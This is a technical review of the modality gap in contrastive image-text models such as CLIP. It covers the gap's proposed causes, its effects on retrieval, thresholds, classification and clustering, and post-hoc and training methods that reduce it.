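Correctly labelled pairs can also be mismatched in this way. The caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs and omits the dog's colour, the weather and the people in the background. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and argue that it is the main cause of the gap. The image encoder doesn't receive the caption, so it cannot determine which details the caption mentions or match the caption's embedding exactly. Once matched pairs are as close as the data allow, the loss can fall further only if images and captions from different pairs move apart. CLIP's loss never compares two images or two captions, so this pressure acts only between the modalities.

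Schrodi and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic images of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit and between one and five of these attributes, as in "yellow-9" or "swelling-thickening-6", while the images stayed the same. The gap after training was smaller when the captions named more attributes. With all five, training closed the gap, although it was large at initialisation. The cone effect is therefore not always enough to leave a gap.

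They then trained three CLIP models on about 9.3 million image-text pairs from CC12M, a web dataset. One model received the full captions, another a random half of each caption, and the third a random quarter. The models trained on fuller captions had smaller gaps. Shortening a caption also produces broken phrases, so this experiment isolates missing information less cleanly than the synthetic one, where the researchers controlled every attribute.

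Shorter captions make the right match less certain, so a well-fitted model should spread its probabilities over more candidates. In a further experiment, Schrodi and colleagues fine-tuned the model trained on full captions on quarter captions, once with a learnable temperature and once with the temperature frozen at about 0.0125. Both versions reached a similar level of uncertainty, but the gap grew considerably more in the frozen one. This fits the calculation above, in which a larger gap has the same effect as a higher temperature. Schrodi and colleagues do not claim that the gap itself raised the uncertainty, since it may only accompany other changes in the embeddings.

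Imperfect pairs can produce a gap even at the lowest possible loss. In a toy example, Schrodi and colleagues placed two images and two captions on a circle, with data that contained each correct pair twice and each incorrect pair once. They searched positions in six-degree steps and found that the loss was lowest when each caption was 84 degrees from its own image. When the data contained only correct pairs, the loss was lowest when each caption lay exactly on its image. So the no-gap minimum that Yi and colleagues derived depends on every item having one perfect partner.

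In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers and colleagues dispute that information imbalance causes the gap. They analyse two images that share a single caption and show that the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. However, their example has no second caption, so the model has no captions to tell apart. Schrodi and colleagues had repeated the correct pairs in their own example to rule out a solution in which every point coincides. The counterexample shows that sharing a caption is not enough to produce a gap, but it is little evidence about datasets with many different captions.

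Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024) also connect the two factors in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*. They analyze training mathematically and find that both the learned temperature and mismatched pairs influence the gap.

### Two encoders for the same kind of image

A gap can form without any text. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder. They trained the model on 2,048 photographs from MS COCO, giving both encoders the same photograph each time. The two encoders had different random weights, but a fixed transformation made their outputs overlap at the start. The setup therefore had no initial gap, no mismatched pairs and no difference in information between the paired inputs.

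After 1,200 epochs, the loss had fallen to zero. The distance between the means had grown from 0.00 to only 0.06, but a linear classifier's accuracy in identifying which encoder had produced an embedding had risen from 50% to 100%. Fahim and colleagues concluded that the loss itself creates the separation and proposed calling it the "contrastive gap".

Schrodi and colleagues repeated the experiment with identical starting weights and obtained almost the same distance, 0.058. The Relative Modality Gap, which compares the distance between matched pairs with the spread within each modality, stayed close to zero at 0.006. They then randomly cropped and resized the second photograph half of the time, so the encoders often received different information. The distance rose to 0.265 and the Relative Modality Gap to 0.149.

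Mager and colleagues gave the encoders two versions of each handwritten digit, altered by random rotation, cropping, contrast changes and noise. The encoders were small vision transformers that started with identical weights but trained separately. Their outputs overlapped at initialisation and separated as soon as training began at a temperature of 0.01.

| Experiment | What the two encoders received | Final distance between means |
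|---|---|---|
| Fahim and colleagues | The same photograph | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same photograph | 0.058 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | The same photograph, with one copy cropped half of the time | 0.265 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | Two distorted versions of a digit | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09 | Two distorted versions of a digit | 0.07 |

The experiments used different images and networks, so the distances are not strictly comparable between teams, but the teams' own comparisons agree. The gap was tiny when both encoders received identical information, and it grew when Schrodi and colleagues made the inputs differ. In the digit experiment, a linear classifier could identify which encoder had produced an embedding perfectly at low temperatures but did no better than chance at high ones, with a sharp change at about 0.09.

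Mager and colleagues hypothesised that the gap comes from using InfoNCE with independent encoders rather than from the data, the initialisation, the number of dimensions or the temperature. Their results support ruling out initialisation, because the encoders started out identical. But the results contradict the claim about temperature, since the same pair of encoders left almost no gap at a temperature of 0.09. The paper therefore limits the effect to low temperatures in its conclusions.

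Because the image and text encoders have independent weights, training can lower some of the scores of mismatched pairs by moving the two groups of embeddings apart. This would be difficult with a single encoder, since any change to its weights affects both groups. Mager et al. and Fahim et al. each used this reasoning to design a loss that also compares embeddings within a modality.

Fahim and colleagues add that the gap depends on the number of dimensions, though this remains unclear. When they trained CLIP on 1,000 MS COCO pairs with only three dimensions, the image and text embeddings began in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged into rings and then spread over the sphere. They also fine-tuned CLIP with 32, 64 and 128 dimensions, which left gaps of 0.10, 0.31 and 0.66. Liang and colleagues found no such trend when they trained four models with 64 to 512 dimensions from scratch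 on three million captioned images. All four gaps were between 0.34 and 0.35. Fahim and colleagues' fine-tuned models had randomly initialised final layers and were trained for only nine epochs on MS COCO, so the increase might partly reflect incomplete training.

### How gradient descent can preserve a gap

An initial gap can also survive when every pair matches perfectly. The loss is close to zero whenever each item is clearly nearer to its partner than to any other item of the opposite modality, even if the image and text embeddings are far apart as groups. Chowers and colleagues explain how gradient descent can end up in such an arrangement. They treat the embeddings as points that can move freely, without encoders, and use squared distances instead of cosines. For vectors of length one, their loss is equivalent to CLIP's, except that a temperature of 1 in theirs corresponds to 0.5 in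 CLIP's.

Each step of gradient descent moves caption i in proportion to

$$(x_i-y_i)+\sum_k w_{ki}\,(y_i-x_k),\qquad w_{ki}=\tfrac12\,(p_{ki}+q_{ki})$$

Here $p_{ki}$ is the probability that the model assigns to caption i when matching image k, and $q_{ki}$ is the probability that it assigns to image k when matching caption i. The first term pulls caption i towards its own image, and the sum pushes it away from all the images with a total weight of $(1+S_i)/2$, where $S_i=\sum_k p_{ki}$ is the total probability that the model assigns to caption i across the images.

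If the images and captions form two tight, distant clusters, all the images lie in nearly the same direction from any caption. The pull and the push then act along the same line. A caption moves away from the images if $S_i$ is greater than 1 and towards them if it is less than 1. To a first approximation,

$$S_i-1\approx\frac{2\,\Delta\cdot(y_i-\bar y)}{\tau}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap vector and $\bar y$ is the mean of the captions. Captions on the near side of their cluster have a higher $S_i$ and move back, while captions on the far side move forward. The values of $S_i$ always average exactly 1, so these movements largely cancel out and the mean stays roughly where it was. The cluster becomes flatter along the gap, but the gap does not close. The images behave in the same way.

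This theorem, the first of the paper's two on how the gap forms, assumes that each cluster is much smaller than the distance between the clusters. Chowers and colleagues tested this assumption with 50 random initialisations of CLIP on 5,000 images and texts from Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and found that distances within a modality were much smaller than the gap. The approximation for $S_i$ also requires the spread along the gap to be small compared with the temperature, which is hard to satisfy when the temperature is 0.01.

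The second theorem describes what happens after the clusters become flat. Suppose every image has the value $a$ along some direction and every caption has the value $b$. The pull on a caption along that direction is $a-b$, and the push is $(a-b)(1+S_i)/2$. If $S_i$ equals 1, they cancel, so training no longer changes the gap, but it continues to align the pairs in all other directions. In the end, the same vector separates every image from its caption, and this vector is perpendicular to the variation within each modality.

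For the cancellation to hold, every caption must receive a total probability of 1 from the images, and every image must receive 1 from the captions. A table of probabilities with this property is called doubly stochastic. Suppose the model gives captions A and B probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one image, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. Each caption then receives 1 in total. If the probabilities for the second image were 0.3 and 0.7 instead, caption A would receive 1.2 and move away from the images, while caption B would receive 0.8 and move towards them, so the captions would no longer have the same value along the gap.

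The condition holds approximately when the model confidently matches every item to its partner. In simulations, Chowers and colleagues found that the totals approached 1 as training progressed. The theorem assumes that the condition holds from the moment the clusters become flat, but the paper does not prove that training will satisfy it. The simulated gaps closed at temperatures of 1 or more in their formula.

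Real CLIP embeddings only partly fit the theorem's prediction, since the constant offset accounts for about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption. The theorem assumes that training can align each pair perfectly in every direction except the gap. Captions that omit details could prevent this and so explain some of the remaining distance.

### Whether the cone effect is necessary

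Chowers and colleagues' explanation depends on the cone effect to produce the two separate clusters. In their simulations, a gap that started at zero stayed at zero at every temperature. Mager and colleagues, however, found a gap of 0.75 between encoders that began with identical weights, and Liang and colleagues trained a version of CLIP whose gap started at 0.04 and also ended near 0.75.

Differences between the setups may explain this conflict. The simulated points could move freely, and each had one perfect partner, so training could remove every matching error. An encoder that receives distorted digits or incomplete captions will still make some mistakes, and at a low temperature it can reduce the loss from them by moving the modalities apart. A gap can therefore form without the cone effect, although the two runs by Liang and colleagues suggest the effect can make the final gap larger.

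The results on synthetic digits are harder for Chowers and colleagues to explain. With complete captions, Schrodi and colleagues started from a large gap and closed it, whereas the two theorems predict that a gap between tight, distant clusters will persist. The theorems' assumptions, particularly the one about doubly stochastic probabilities, may have failed early in that training run, but neither paper tests this.

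Yi and colleagues reject the cone effect as a cause for a different reason. They model each modality as a cone of fixed width and prove that the loss is still lowest when the centres of the two cones coincide. This is consistent with Chowers and colleagues, who agree that the loss is lowest with no gap but argue that gradient descent can stop before reaching that point.

The two papers do conflict over dimension collapse, in which embeddings occupy only some of the available dimensions. Yi and colleagues found this in CLIP's embeddings of MS COCO and call it the true origin of the gap. They prove that if images and captions lie in two different hyperplanes (flat subspaces with one dimension fewer than the full space), then at the lowest loss their centres are separated by the smallest angle allowed between the hyperplanes. But the theorem assumes the different hyperplanes and a minimum angle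 above zero, so it shows that collapse can leave a gap but not why training would keep the modalities in different hyperplanes.

In simulations by Chowers and colleagues, clusters that started with equal variance in every dimension ended with a gap, and clusters that started completely flat ended without one, so collapse at the start was neither necessary nor sufficient for a gap. The flat clusters lost their shape because their $S_i$ values were unequal at first, which moved some points away from the other modality more than others. The two accounts still have something in common, because the flattening along the gap that Chowers and colleagues describe is itself the loss of a dimension.

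The temperature and caption explanations are easier to combine. Incomplete or mismatched captions cause errors, a low temperature increases the loss from those errors, and separate encoders let the two sets of embeddings move apart in response. The experiments with two image encoders support this combined explanation most directly, because they produced a gap without text or an initial separation. None of the training experiments used close to the 400 million pairs that CLIP was trained on, so they do not establish how much each factor contributed to CLIP's gap.

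## When the offset changes a decision

A gap of 0.82 barely changes CLIP's training loss, but a search tool or filter may use the scores differently. Whether the gap affects the tool's or filter's output depends on which scores are compared, and a simplified model is enough to show which comparisons the gap affects.

### A constant in every score

Suppose again that the gap is a constant offset, with every image at $a$ and every text at $-a$ along the gap direction. The rest of each embedding carries the meaning. Let $c$ be the cosine between these remaining parts for two items, or their similarity in meaning. The scores are

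$$s_{\text{image-text}}=(1-a^2)\,c-a^2,\qquad s_{\text{same modality}}=(1-a^2)\,c+a^2$$

With centres 0.82 apart, $a$ is 0.41. An image and a text score $0.83c-0.17$, while two texts score $0.83c+0.17$.

| Similarity in meaning to a text query (c) | Score of an image | Score of a text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 1.0 | 0.66 | 1.00 |

This model is a simplification, because in real CLIP embeddings the constant offset accounts for only about half of the squared distance between an image and its caption. The model also assumes that $c$ means the same thing for two texts as for an image and a text, although CLIP's loss never compares two texts. *Cross the Gap* (2025) notes that two captions at the same distance from an image may be identical or may lie on opposite sides of it. If both have a cosine of 0.30 with the image, their cosine with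 each other could be anything from -0.82 to 1.

### Candidates of one modality

When a system ranks captions for an image, every score includes the same offset of -0.17, so the offset doesn't affect the order. The same is true when it ranks images for a text query or chooses among class descriptions in zero-shot classification. When it ranks photographs by similarity to another photograph, the offset is +0.17 for all of them, which also leaves the order unchanged.

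Schrodi and colleagues found an example of this in MIT-States, a collection of photographs of objects in different conditions. For each attribute, they averaged the text embeddings of the descriptions that mention it and subtracted the overall text average. The result had a cosine of 0.39 with the corresponding average for images. When they instead shifted each attribute's text average by the gap vector, the cosine rose to 0.86. CLIP's accuracy at recognising attributes stayed at 19.7%, because the shift made every candidate more similar to the images without changing which one ranked first.

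### Images and texts in one ranking

If images and texts are ranked together for the same query, the constants differ and no longer cancel. With a text query, each image scores $2a^2$, or 0.34, lower than a text with the same meaning. An image that matches the query perfectly scores 0.664 and ranks below a text with a $c$ of 0.6, which scores 0.667. An image outranks a text only if its similarity in meaning to the query is at least 0.40 higher. With an image query, images have the advantage.

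The problem may be even larger for real CLIP embeddings. Matched pairs average about 0.30, compared with 0.51 for two arbitrary captions in the text encoder's final layer, so a typical unrelated caption may outrank the right image. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) reports this kind of error in collections that mix screenshots and text documents.

### Thresholds

A threshold compares a score with a fixed number, so there is no second score to cancel the constant offset. In the simplified model, an image needs a similarity in meaning of about 0.80 to pass a threshold of 0.5, but a text needs only 0.40. A threshold calibrated on texts would therefore miss many relevant images, and one calibrated on images would accept many irrelevant texts.

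The measured averages allow a rough check. For embeddings of length one, the average cosine within a modality equals the squared length of its mean (apart from the comparison of each item with itself). The average score between an arbitrary image and an arbitrary caption is therefore

$$\mu_x\cdot\mu_y=\tfrac12\big(\|\mu_x\|^2+\|\mu_y\|^2-\|\Delta\|^2\big)\approx\tfrac12(0.47+0.51-0.67)\approx 0.15$$

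A threshold of 0.25 would fall between this average and the 0.30 for matched pairs. But about three quarters of the caption pairs that Liang and colleagues compared scored 0.44 or higher, so most unrelated texts would pass the same threshold. This calculation assumes that the averages from the encoders' final layers also apply in the shared space.

Adding scores together can cause a similar problem. Some methods classify an image by combining its similarity to class descriptions with its similarity to a few labelled example images. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) reports that researchers have questioned this practice because the image-image scores are much higher than the image-text scores. A constant offset would cancel if every class had both kinds of score with the same weights, but not if some classes had only example images and others only descriptions.

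### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes $f(z)=w\cdot z+b$ from an embedding $z$, where the vector $w$ contains its weights and $b$ is a constant called the intercept. For an image and a text with the same meaning, the outputs differ by

$$f(x)-f(y)=w\cdot\Delta$$

An image and a text with the same meaning get the same score if the classifier's weight vector $w$ is orthogonal to the gap vector. If $w$ has length one and a cosine of 0.2 with a gap vector of length 0.8, every image scores 0.16 higher than the matching text, which can put the two on opposite sides of the classifier's boundary.

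Whether $w$ has a component along the gap direction depends on the training data. In data from a single modality, the value along that direction is constant and cannot help separate the classes, so a classifier with a free intercept and a penalty on large weights learns a weight of zero there. A classifier without an intercept can use the weight along the gap as a substitute, but that weight's contribution changes sign when the classifier is applied to the other modality.

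A classifier trained on both modalities can learn to use the gap. If most of the harmful examples are texts and most of the harmless ones are images, the gap direction predicts the label. The classifier will then tend to rate texts as more harmful than images with the same meaning.

### Why an orthogonal shift preserves nearest neighbours

In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers and colleagues prove two theorems about comparisons between modalities. The first concerns a set of candidates, such as the captions in an archive, and a vector $v$ along which they all have the same value. Adding any multiple of $v$ to every candidate leaves the nearest candidate to each query unchanged. For a query $y$ and a candidate $x$,

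$$\|y-(x+\alpha v)\|^2=\|y-x\|^2+2\alpha\,x\cdot v-2\alpha\,y\cdot v+\alpha^2\|v\|^2$$

The last two terms do not involve the candidate, and $x\cdot v$ is the same for all candidates by assumption. The shift therefore changes all the squared distances by the same amount and preserves the whole ranking. The theorem holds whether the shift narrows the gap, widens it or moves the candidates past the queries. Rescaling the shifted candidates to length one also preserves the ranking, because they all have the same length after the shift.

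If the gap vector satisfies this assumption, closing the gap cannot change the accuracy of zero-shot classification or of retrieval from one modality. The theorem does not cover collections that mix images and text, because the shift moves only some of the candidates.

### Why a smaller gap makes decisions more stable

The second theorem concerns small errors in the candidate embeddings. Take two class descriptions $x_1$ and $x_2$, place the origin at their midpoint, and let $w=x_1-x_2$. An image $y$ is closer to the first description if $w\cdot y$ is positive. Noise changes $w$ to $w+\eta$, so the decision survives if

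$$w\cdot y+\eta\cdot y>0,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\eta\cdot y)=2\sigma^2\|y\|^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in each entry of a description's embedding. Moving the image towards the descriptions along an orthogonal gap leaves the margin $w\cdot y$ unchanged but shortens $y$. The noise then has less effect on the decision, although the margin is the same. Geometrically, noise rotates the boundary between the two descriptions, and a rotation displaces the boundary more at a greater distance from the midpoint.

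Suppose an image is 0.82 from the midpoint along the gap and 0.84 from it in the other directions, for a total distance of 1.17. If the noise term is normally distributed with a standard deviation equal to the margin, the decision stays the same 84% of the time. Closing the gap reduces the distance to 0.84 and raises this figure to 92%.

The theorem assumes that the noise is uncorrelated between entries and does not move the midpoint. Rounding the embeddings to save storage can nearly meet these conditions. Chowers and colleagues found that rewording the descriptions with a new template changes the entries in a highly correlated way, which violates the first condition. They nevertheless report more stable predictions after closing the gap in several real models.

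### What happens when the gap is only nearly orthogonal

The two theorems require candidates with exactly the same value along the gap, but real class descriptions differ slightly. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato and colleagues worked out the consequences for a method that subtracts $\alpha\Delta$ from each image and adds it to each description. Before rescaling, the new score for image $x$ and class description $t_c$ is

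$$(x-\alpha\Delta)\cdot(t_c+\alpha\Delta)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot\Delta-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\|\Delta\|^2$$

For a given image, only the term $-\alpha\,\Delta\cdot t_c$ adds a different amount for each class. It acts as a bonus, the same for every image, that is larger for descriptions farther from the images along the gap. The bonus comes entirely from moving the image, because adding the same vector to every description changes all of an image's dot products by the same amount.

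Small differences between class descriptions along the gap direction can change a prediction. If two descriptions have values of -0.41 and -0.46, closing a gap of 0.82 completely with $\alpha=0.5$ raises the second class's score relative to the first by $0.5\times0.82\times0.05$, or about 0.02. The second class would then overtake the first on any image where it had trailed by less than that.

Sato and colleagues tested this on ten image datasets. At $\alpha=0.5$, classes with a larger bonus received more predictions in every dataset, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. At the least accurate settings, 33,804 correct predictions became wrong, and on average 67% of these errors fell in the five most common wrong classes. Subtracting the calculated bonus from the scores made the predictions less concentrated in all ten datasets and usually recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is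 good evidence that the bonus causes some of the errors. Milder shifts could help, since at the most accurate settings 3,487 predictions changed from wrong to correct and 1,556 from correct to wrong.

Sharma and Saxena obtained a similar result by subtracting only the average image value along the dominant direction from each image. Averaged over three encoders and five datasets, this changed 27% of zero-shot predictions but lowered accuracy by only 2.06 percentage points, from 60.71% to 58.65%. The drop was small because 7.82% of all predictions went from correct to wrong while 5.76% went from wrong to correct, and the remaining changes replaced one wrong label with another.

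Caption and image retrieval also got worse when Sharma and Saxena removed each embedding's own value along this direction. Average recall fell by 7.1 points, or by 14.3 points when they also rescaled the embeddings to length one. Removing different values leaves embeddings of different lengths, so rescaling multiplies some candidates' scores more than others. If the offset were exactly constant, every candidate would have the same multiplier.

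### Shifts on zero-shot tasks

Liang and colleagues varied the size of CLIP's modality gap on five zero-shot tasks and found that the best size depended on the task. Narrowing the gap raised accuracy from 66.58% to 67.37% on CIFAR-100 and from 54.10% to 56.45% on EuroSAT (satellite images). Widening it raised accuracy from 90.13% to 90.81% on CIFAR-10 and from 53.89% to 53.96% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

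The fifth task, Hateful Memes, is closest to content moderation. CLIP classified each image as "a meme." or "a hatespeech meme.", and widening the gap changed the AUC from 0.5800 to 0.5811. Random guessing gives 0.5, so CLIP was poor at this task with either gap.

The improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and EuroSAT were statistically significant in a separate test on the full datasets. However, Liang and colleagues tried a range of shifts and reported the best result, which makes an improvement likely to appear even if most shifts do nothing. The best shifts also went in opposite directions on different datasets, which suggests that the class descriptions matter more than the size of the gap.

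### Offensive labels on FairFace

Liang and colleagues also tested how the gap affects offensive errors on FairFace, a dataset of faces labelled by race and gender. CLIP classified 10,954 photographs using 14 descriptions of race and gender, four non-human descriptions, such as "a photo of a gorilla", and three crime-related descriptions, such as "a photo of a thief". The table gives the percentage of photographs for which CLIP's first choice was a non-human or crime-related description.

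| Group | Gap 0.07 | Gap 0.82 (original) | Gap 0.97 | Gap 1.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 42.4 |
| White | 23.7 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 47.8 |
| Indian | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| Latino | 11.9 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Middle Eastern | 16.9 | 6.3 | 5.2 | 21.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| East Asian | 5.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| Overall accuracy | 56.0 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 40.8 |

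A slightly wider gap reduced offensive labels in every group. It also lowered accuracy by 0.78 points, from 58.17% to 57.39%. The paper gives this drop as 0.0008, which is about a tenth of the actual size. Almost closing the gap produced more crime-related labels in every group. At a gap of 1.29, non-human labels became far more common, reaching 40.5% of photographs of Black people and 42.4% of photographs of white people.

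These results depend heavily on the labels. An exactly orthogonal shift would have left every prediction unchanged, so the descriptions must differ along the gap vector. The class bonus could explain the pattern if narrowing the gap favours the crime-related descriptions and widening it favours the non-human ones, but the experiment did not test this. If that is the explanation, the improvement at 0.97 comes from a lower score for some labels, and a different set of offensive labels might need a different shift.

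### Gap size and accuracy across 98 models

Comparing separately trained models avoids the side effects of shifting embeddings, but the models also differ in ways other than the gap. Schrodi and colleagues measured the gap in 98 contrastive models and tested them on caption retrieval from MS COCO and zero-shot classification on ImageNet. Models with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better.

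Model size, embedding size and the amount of training data all correlated more strongly with performance than the gap did. Among models trained on more than 140 million pairs, the rank correlation between model size and performance was 0.58 on MS COCO and 0.62 on ImageNet. A larger model may have both a larger gap and higher accuracy without the gap causing the higher accuracy.

To reduce this problem, Schrodi and colleagues compared only models trained on the same data, using five training datasets with 7 to 20 models each. The correlation between the Relative Modality Gap and performance was now negative in seven of ten comparisons, meaning that smaller gaps tended to go with better results. When they measured the gap as the distance between means, the correlation was negative in six of ten.

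The paper concludes that the gap is worth reducing, but the evidence is weak. Only five of the 20 correlations were statistically significant, and two of those were positive. Both positive correlations came from ImageNet tests of models trained on DataComp-1B, a filtered web dataset. Some of these models combined larger encoders with shortened captions, which could increase both accuracy and the gap. Even models trained on the same data differed in size, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the gap.

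### Clustering by meaning

Clustering depends on absolute distances, so a constant offset can change its results. In the simplified model, an image and a text with exactly the same meaning are 0.82 apart, a squared distance of 0.67, while two images with a $c$ of 0.7 have a squared distance of 0.50. A photograph of a cat could therefore be closer to a photograph of a dog than to the caption "a cat". A clustering algorithm might then separate images from texts before it separates cats from dogs.

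In *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics*, Grassucci and colleagues tested this on MSR-VTT, a collection of captioned videos. They shifted a trained model's embeddings to different gap sizes and measured how well the clusters matched the videos' categories. They used the V-measure, which is high when each cluster contains one category and each category stays in one cluster. Closing the gap raised the V-measure by up to 17.5 points on a 100-point scale and left retrieval almost unchanged, as the constant-offset model predicts.

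They also trained models with two extra losses, one that pulls matched pairs together and one that spreads the centres of those pairs over the sphere. The table compares these models with models from ordinary contrastive training. Recall is the percentage of queries for which the right item ranked first. For MSR-VTT, the retrieval is between text and video.

| Dataset | Gap | V-measure | Recall |
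|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.86 to 0.09 | 67.0 to 67.9 | 82.0 to 82.4 |
| MS COCO | 0.47 to 0.03 | 13.0 to 23.6 | 74.6 to 70.3 |
| MSR-VTT | 0.29 to 0.07 | 23.3 to 32.1 | 34.2 to 32.8 |

Clustering improved by a large margin on MS COCO and MSR-VTT, but retrieval fell by 4.3 points on MS COCO. The size of the gap does not fully explain the clustering results. CIFAR-10 had the largest reduction in the gap but the smallest gain in clustering. On MS COCO, training with a fixed temperature reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.12 but left the V-measure at 13.0. The extra losses also raised the average cosine similarity of matched MS COCO pairs from 0.34 to 0.77 and changed how the embeddings spread, which could have improved the clusters independently of the gap. The shifting experiment on MSR-VTT is therefore clearer evidence that the offset itself harms clustering.

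## Reducing the gap

An engineer can reduce the gap by correcting embeddings after the model produces them or by changing how the model is trained. Corrections take little compute and leave the encoders unchanged. Training changes can reorganise the embedding space more thoroughly, but they usually require re-embedding any existing archive.

### Mean-centring

Mean-centring starts with a reference set of images and texts. The engineer averages the embeddings of each modality, subtracts the matching average from every embedding and rescales the results to length one:

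$$x'=\frac{x-\mu_x}{\|x-\mu_x\|},\qquad y'=\frac{y-\mu_y}{\|y-\mu_y\|}$$

Mean-centring subtracts the image mean from each image embedding and the caption mean from each caption embedding. On the reference set, this reduces CLIP's gap from 0.82 to zero, although rescaling the embeddings afterwards can move the means apart slightly. It also removes the offset that images and captions seem to share. The method requires computing two averages, then doing one subtraction per embedding, with no retraining.

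The correction can change the order of captions for an image. Before rescaling, and apart from a term that is the same for every caption, the new score is

$$(x-\mu_x)\cdot y=x\cdot y-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}x_k\cdot y$$

where the sum covers the N reference images. Each caption therefore loses its average score across those images, and a caption that matches almost everything loses the most. A narrower correction of this kind slightly lowered zero-shot accuracy in Sharma and Saxena's tests. Mean-centring is more useful for searches that rank images and texts together.

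### Shifting along the gap vector

Liang and colleagues moved both modalities along the gap vector Δ and then rescaled them:

$$x'=\frac{x-\lambda\Delta}{\|x-\lambda\Delta\|},\qquad y'=\frac{y+\lambda\Delta}{\|y+\lambda\Delta\|}$$

Before rescaling, λ = 0.5 brings the two means together, λ = 0.25 halves the gap and a negative λ widens it. Rescaling changes the distance again, so the remaining gap was measured after each shift. The method takes about as much computation as mean-centring, but at λ = 0.5 the two means meet halfway between their old positions rather than at zero, so the offset that both modalities share remains.

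Schrodi and colleagues shifted SigLIP's text averages for attributes in UT-Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. The cosine similarity between the text averages and the corresponding image averages rose from 0.44 to 0.87, but as with CLIP on MIT-States, accuracy did not improve, going from 35.4% to 35.1%.

### Projecting the gap vector first

A plain shift can change rankings because real captions differ slightly along the gap vector. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* describes a way to avoid this. To rank captions for an image, the algorithm finds the captions' principal components, which are the perpendicular directions in which they vary. It then removes the part of the gap vector that lies along those components and adds the rest to every caption:

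$$\Delta'=\Delta-VV^{\top}\Delta,\qquad y_i\leftarrow y_i+\alpha\Delta'$$

The columns of V are the principal components, and α sets how much of the gap to close. All the captions have the same value along Δ′, so the shift preserves their ranking for every image. The encoders don't need retraining, but the algorithm must recompute the components when the set of captions changes.

This works well for a small set of candidates. Ten class descriptions vary in at most nine directions, which leaves most of a 512-dimensional space free. A varied archive of more than 512 captions can vary in every direction, in which case Δ′ is zero and the gap remains. Chowers and colleagues offer a looser version that ignores components with little variance. Ignoring more components closes more of the gap, but it allows more rankings to change and can lower accuracy.

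### Noise, rounding and rephrasing

If closing the gap leaves the order of the captions the same, its benefit has to come from stability. Chowers and colleagues measured stability as the share of queries that keep the same nearest candidate after independent Gaussian noise is added to each entry of the text embeddings. They used 100 random samples per setting and tested zero-shot classification and A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs.

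Closing the gap increased stability for every model and task, and widening it reduced stability. Accuracy without noise did not change. Other kinds of independent noise gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The noise there had a standard deviation of 0.025 per entry, or a length of about 0.57 in 512 dimensions, which is large for embeddings of length one.

The second test used quantisation, which saves storage by rounding each entry of an embedding to one of a fixed number of levels. CLIP embeddings kept more of their nearest neighbours after rounding when the gap was smaller. Rounding errors do not always average to zero, so the best shift was the one that minimised the gap between the rounded embeddings.

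The levels in this test ran from -3 to 3, a much wider range than the embeddings occupy. Each embedding has length one, so none of its 512 entries can exceed 1 in magnitude, and a typical entry is about 0.04. Even with 256 levels, the step between levels would be 0.023, about half a typical entry. A storage system that fitted its levels to the actual values would introduce less error and probably benefit less from closing the gap.

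To test the effect of rephrasing, Chowers and colleagues joined each A-OKVQA question to its possible answers and embedded the results. For each question, they made 500 draws of one correct answer, from up to ten that people had given, and three wrong ones from the whole collection of answers. Accuracy on these draws rose substantially as the gap closed, while accuracy on the original answers stayed the same.

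Their theorem about noise does not explain this improvement, because rewording does not act like independent noise. Rewording also causes almost no variation along the gap. Shifting all candidates equally can change their order only if they differ in the direction of the shift, so the substituted answers must have differed along the gap. The wrong answers were also new texts rather than paraphrases, so the experiment tested more than rephrasing.

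### A learned linear map

A shift moves every text embedding by the same vector, whereas a matrix can rotate and stretch the embeddings. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained such a matrix to stop CLIP from confusing captions like "an orange square and a blue triangle" with versions that swap the colours. Linear probes could recover each object's colour from image or text embeddings alone, so both contained the information, but comparing image and text embeddings did not make use of it.

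The new score for image x and caption y is $x\cdot(Ay)$, where A is a learned matrix. A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves the original score unchanged, and is trained on embeddings that the frozen encoders have already computed. For each caption, the algorithm creates a wrong version by shuffling its nouns and adjectives. It then trains A with CLIP's contrastive loss, which now compares each image with twice as many texts. The matrix adds about 262,000 parameters to the 151 million in the smaller CLIP model.

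| Test | CLIP | Map trained on MS COCO | Map trained on CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the image for a caption, MS COCO | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Finding the caption for an image, MS COCO | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Recognising relations between objects, ARO | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Zero-shot classification, CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Zero-shot classification, ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

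The version trained on CC3M, a collection of three million image-caption pairs from the web, improved retrieval less in one direction and made it worse in the other, so part of the improvement on MS COCO probably comes from training on similar data. Both versions classified ImageNet images less accurately than the original model.

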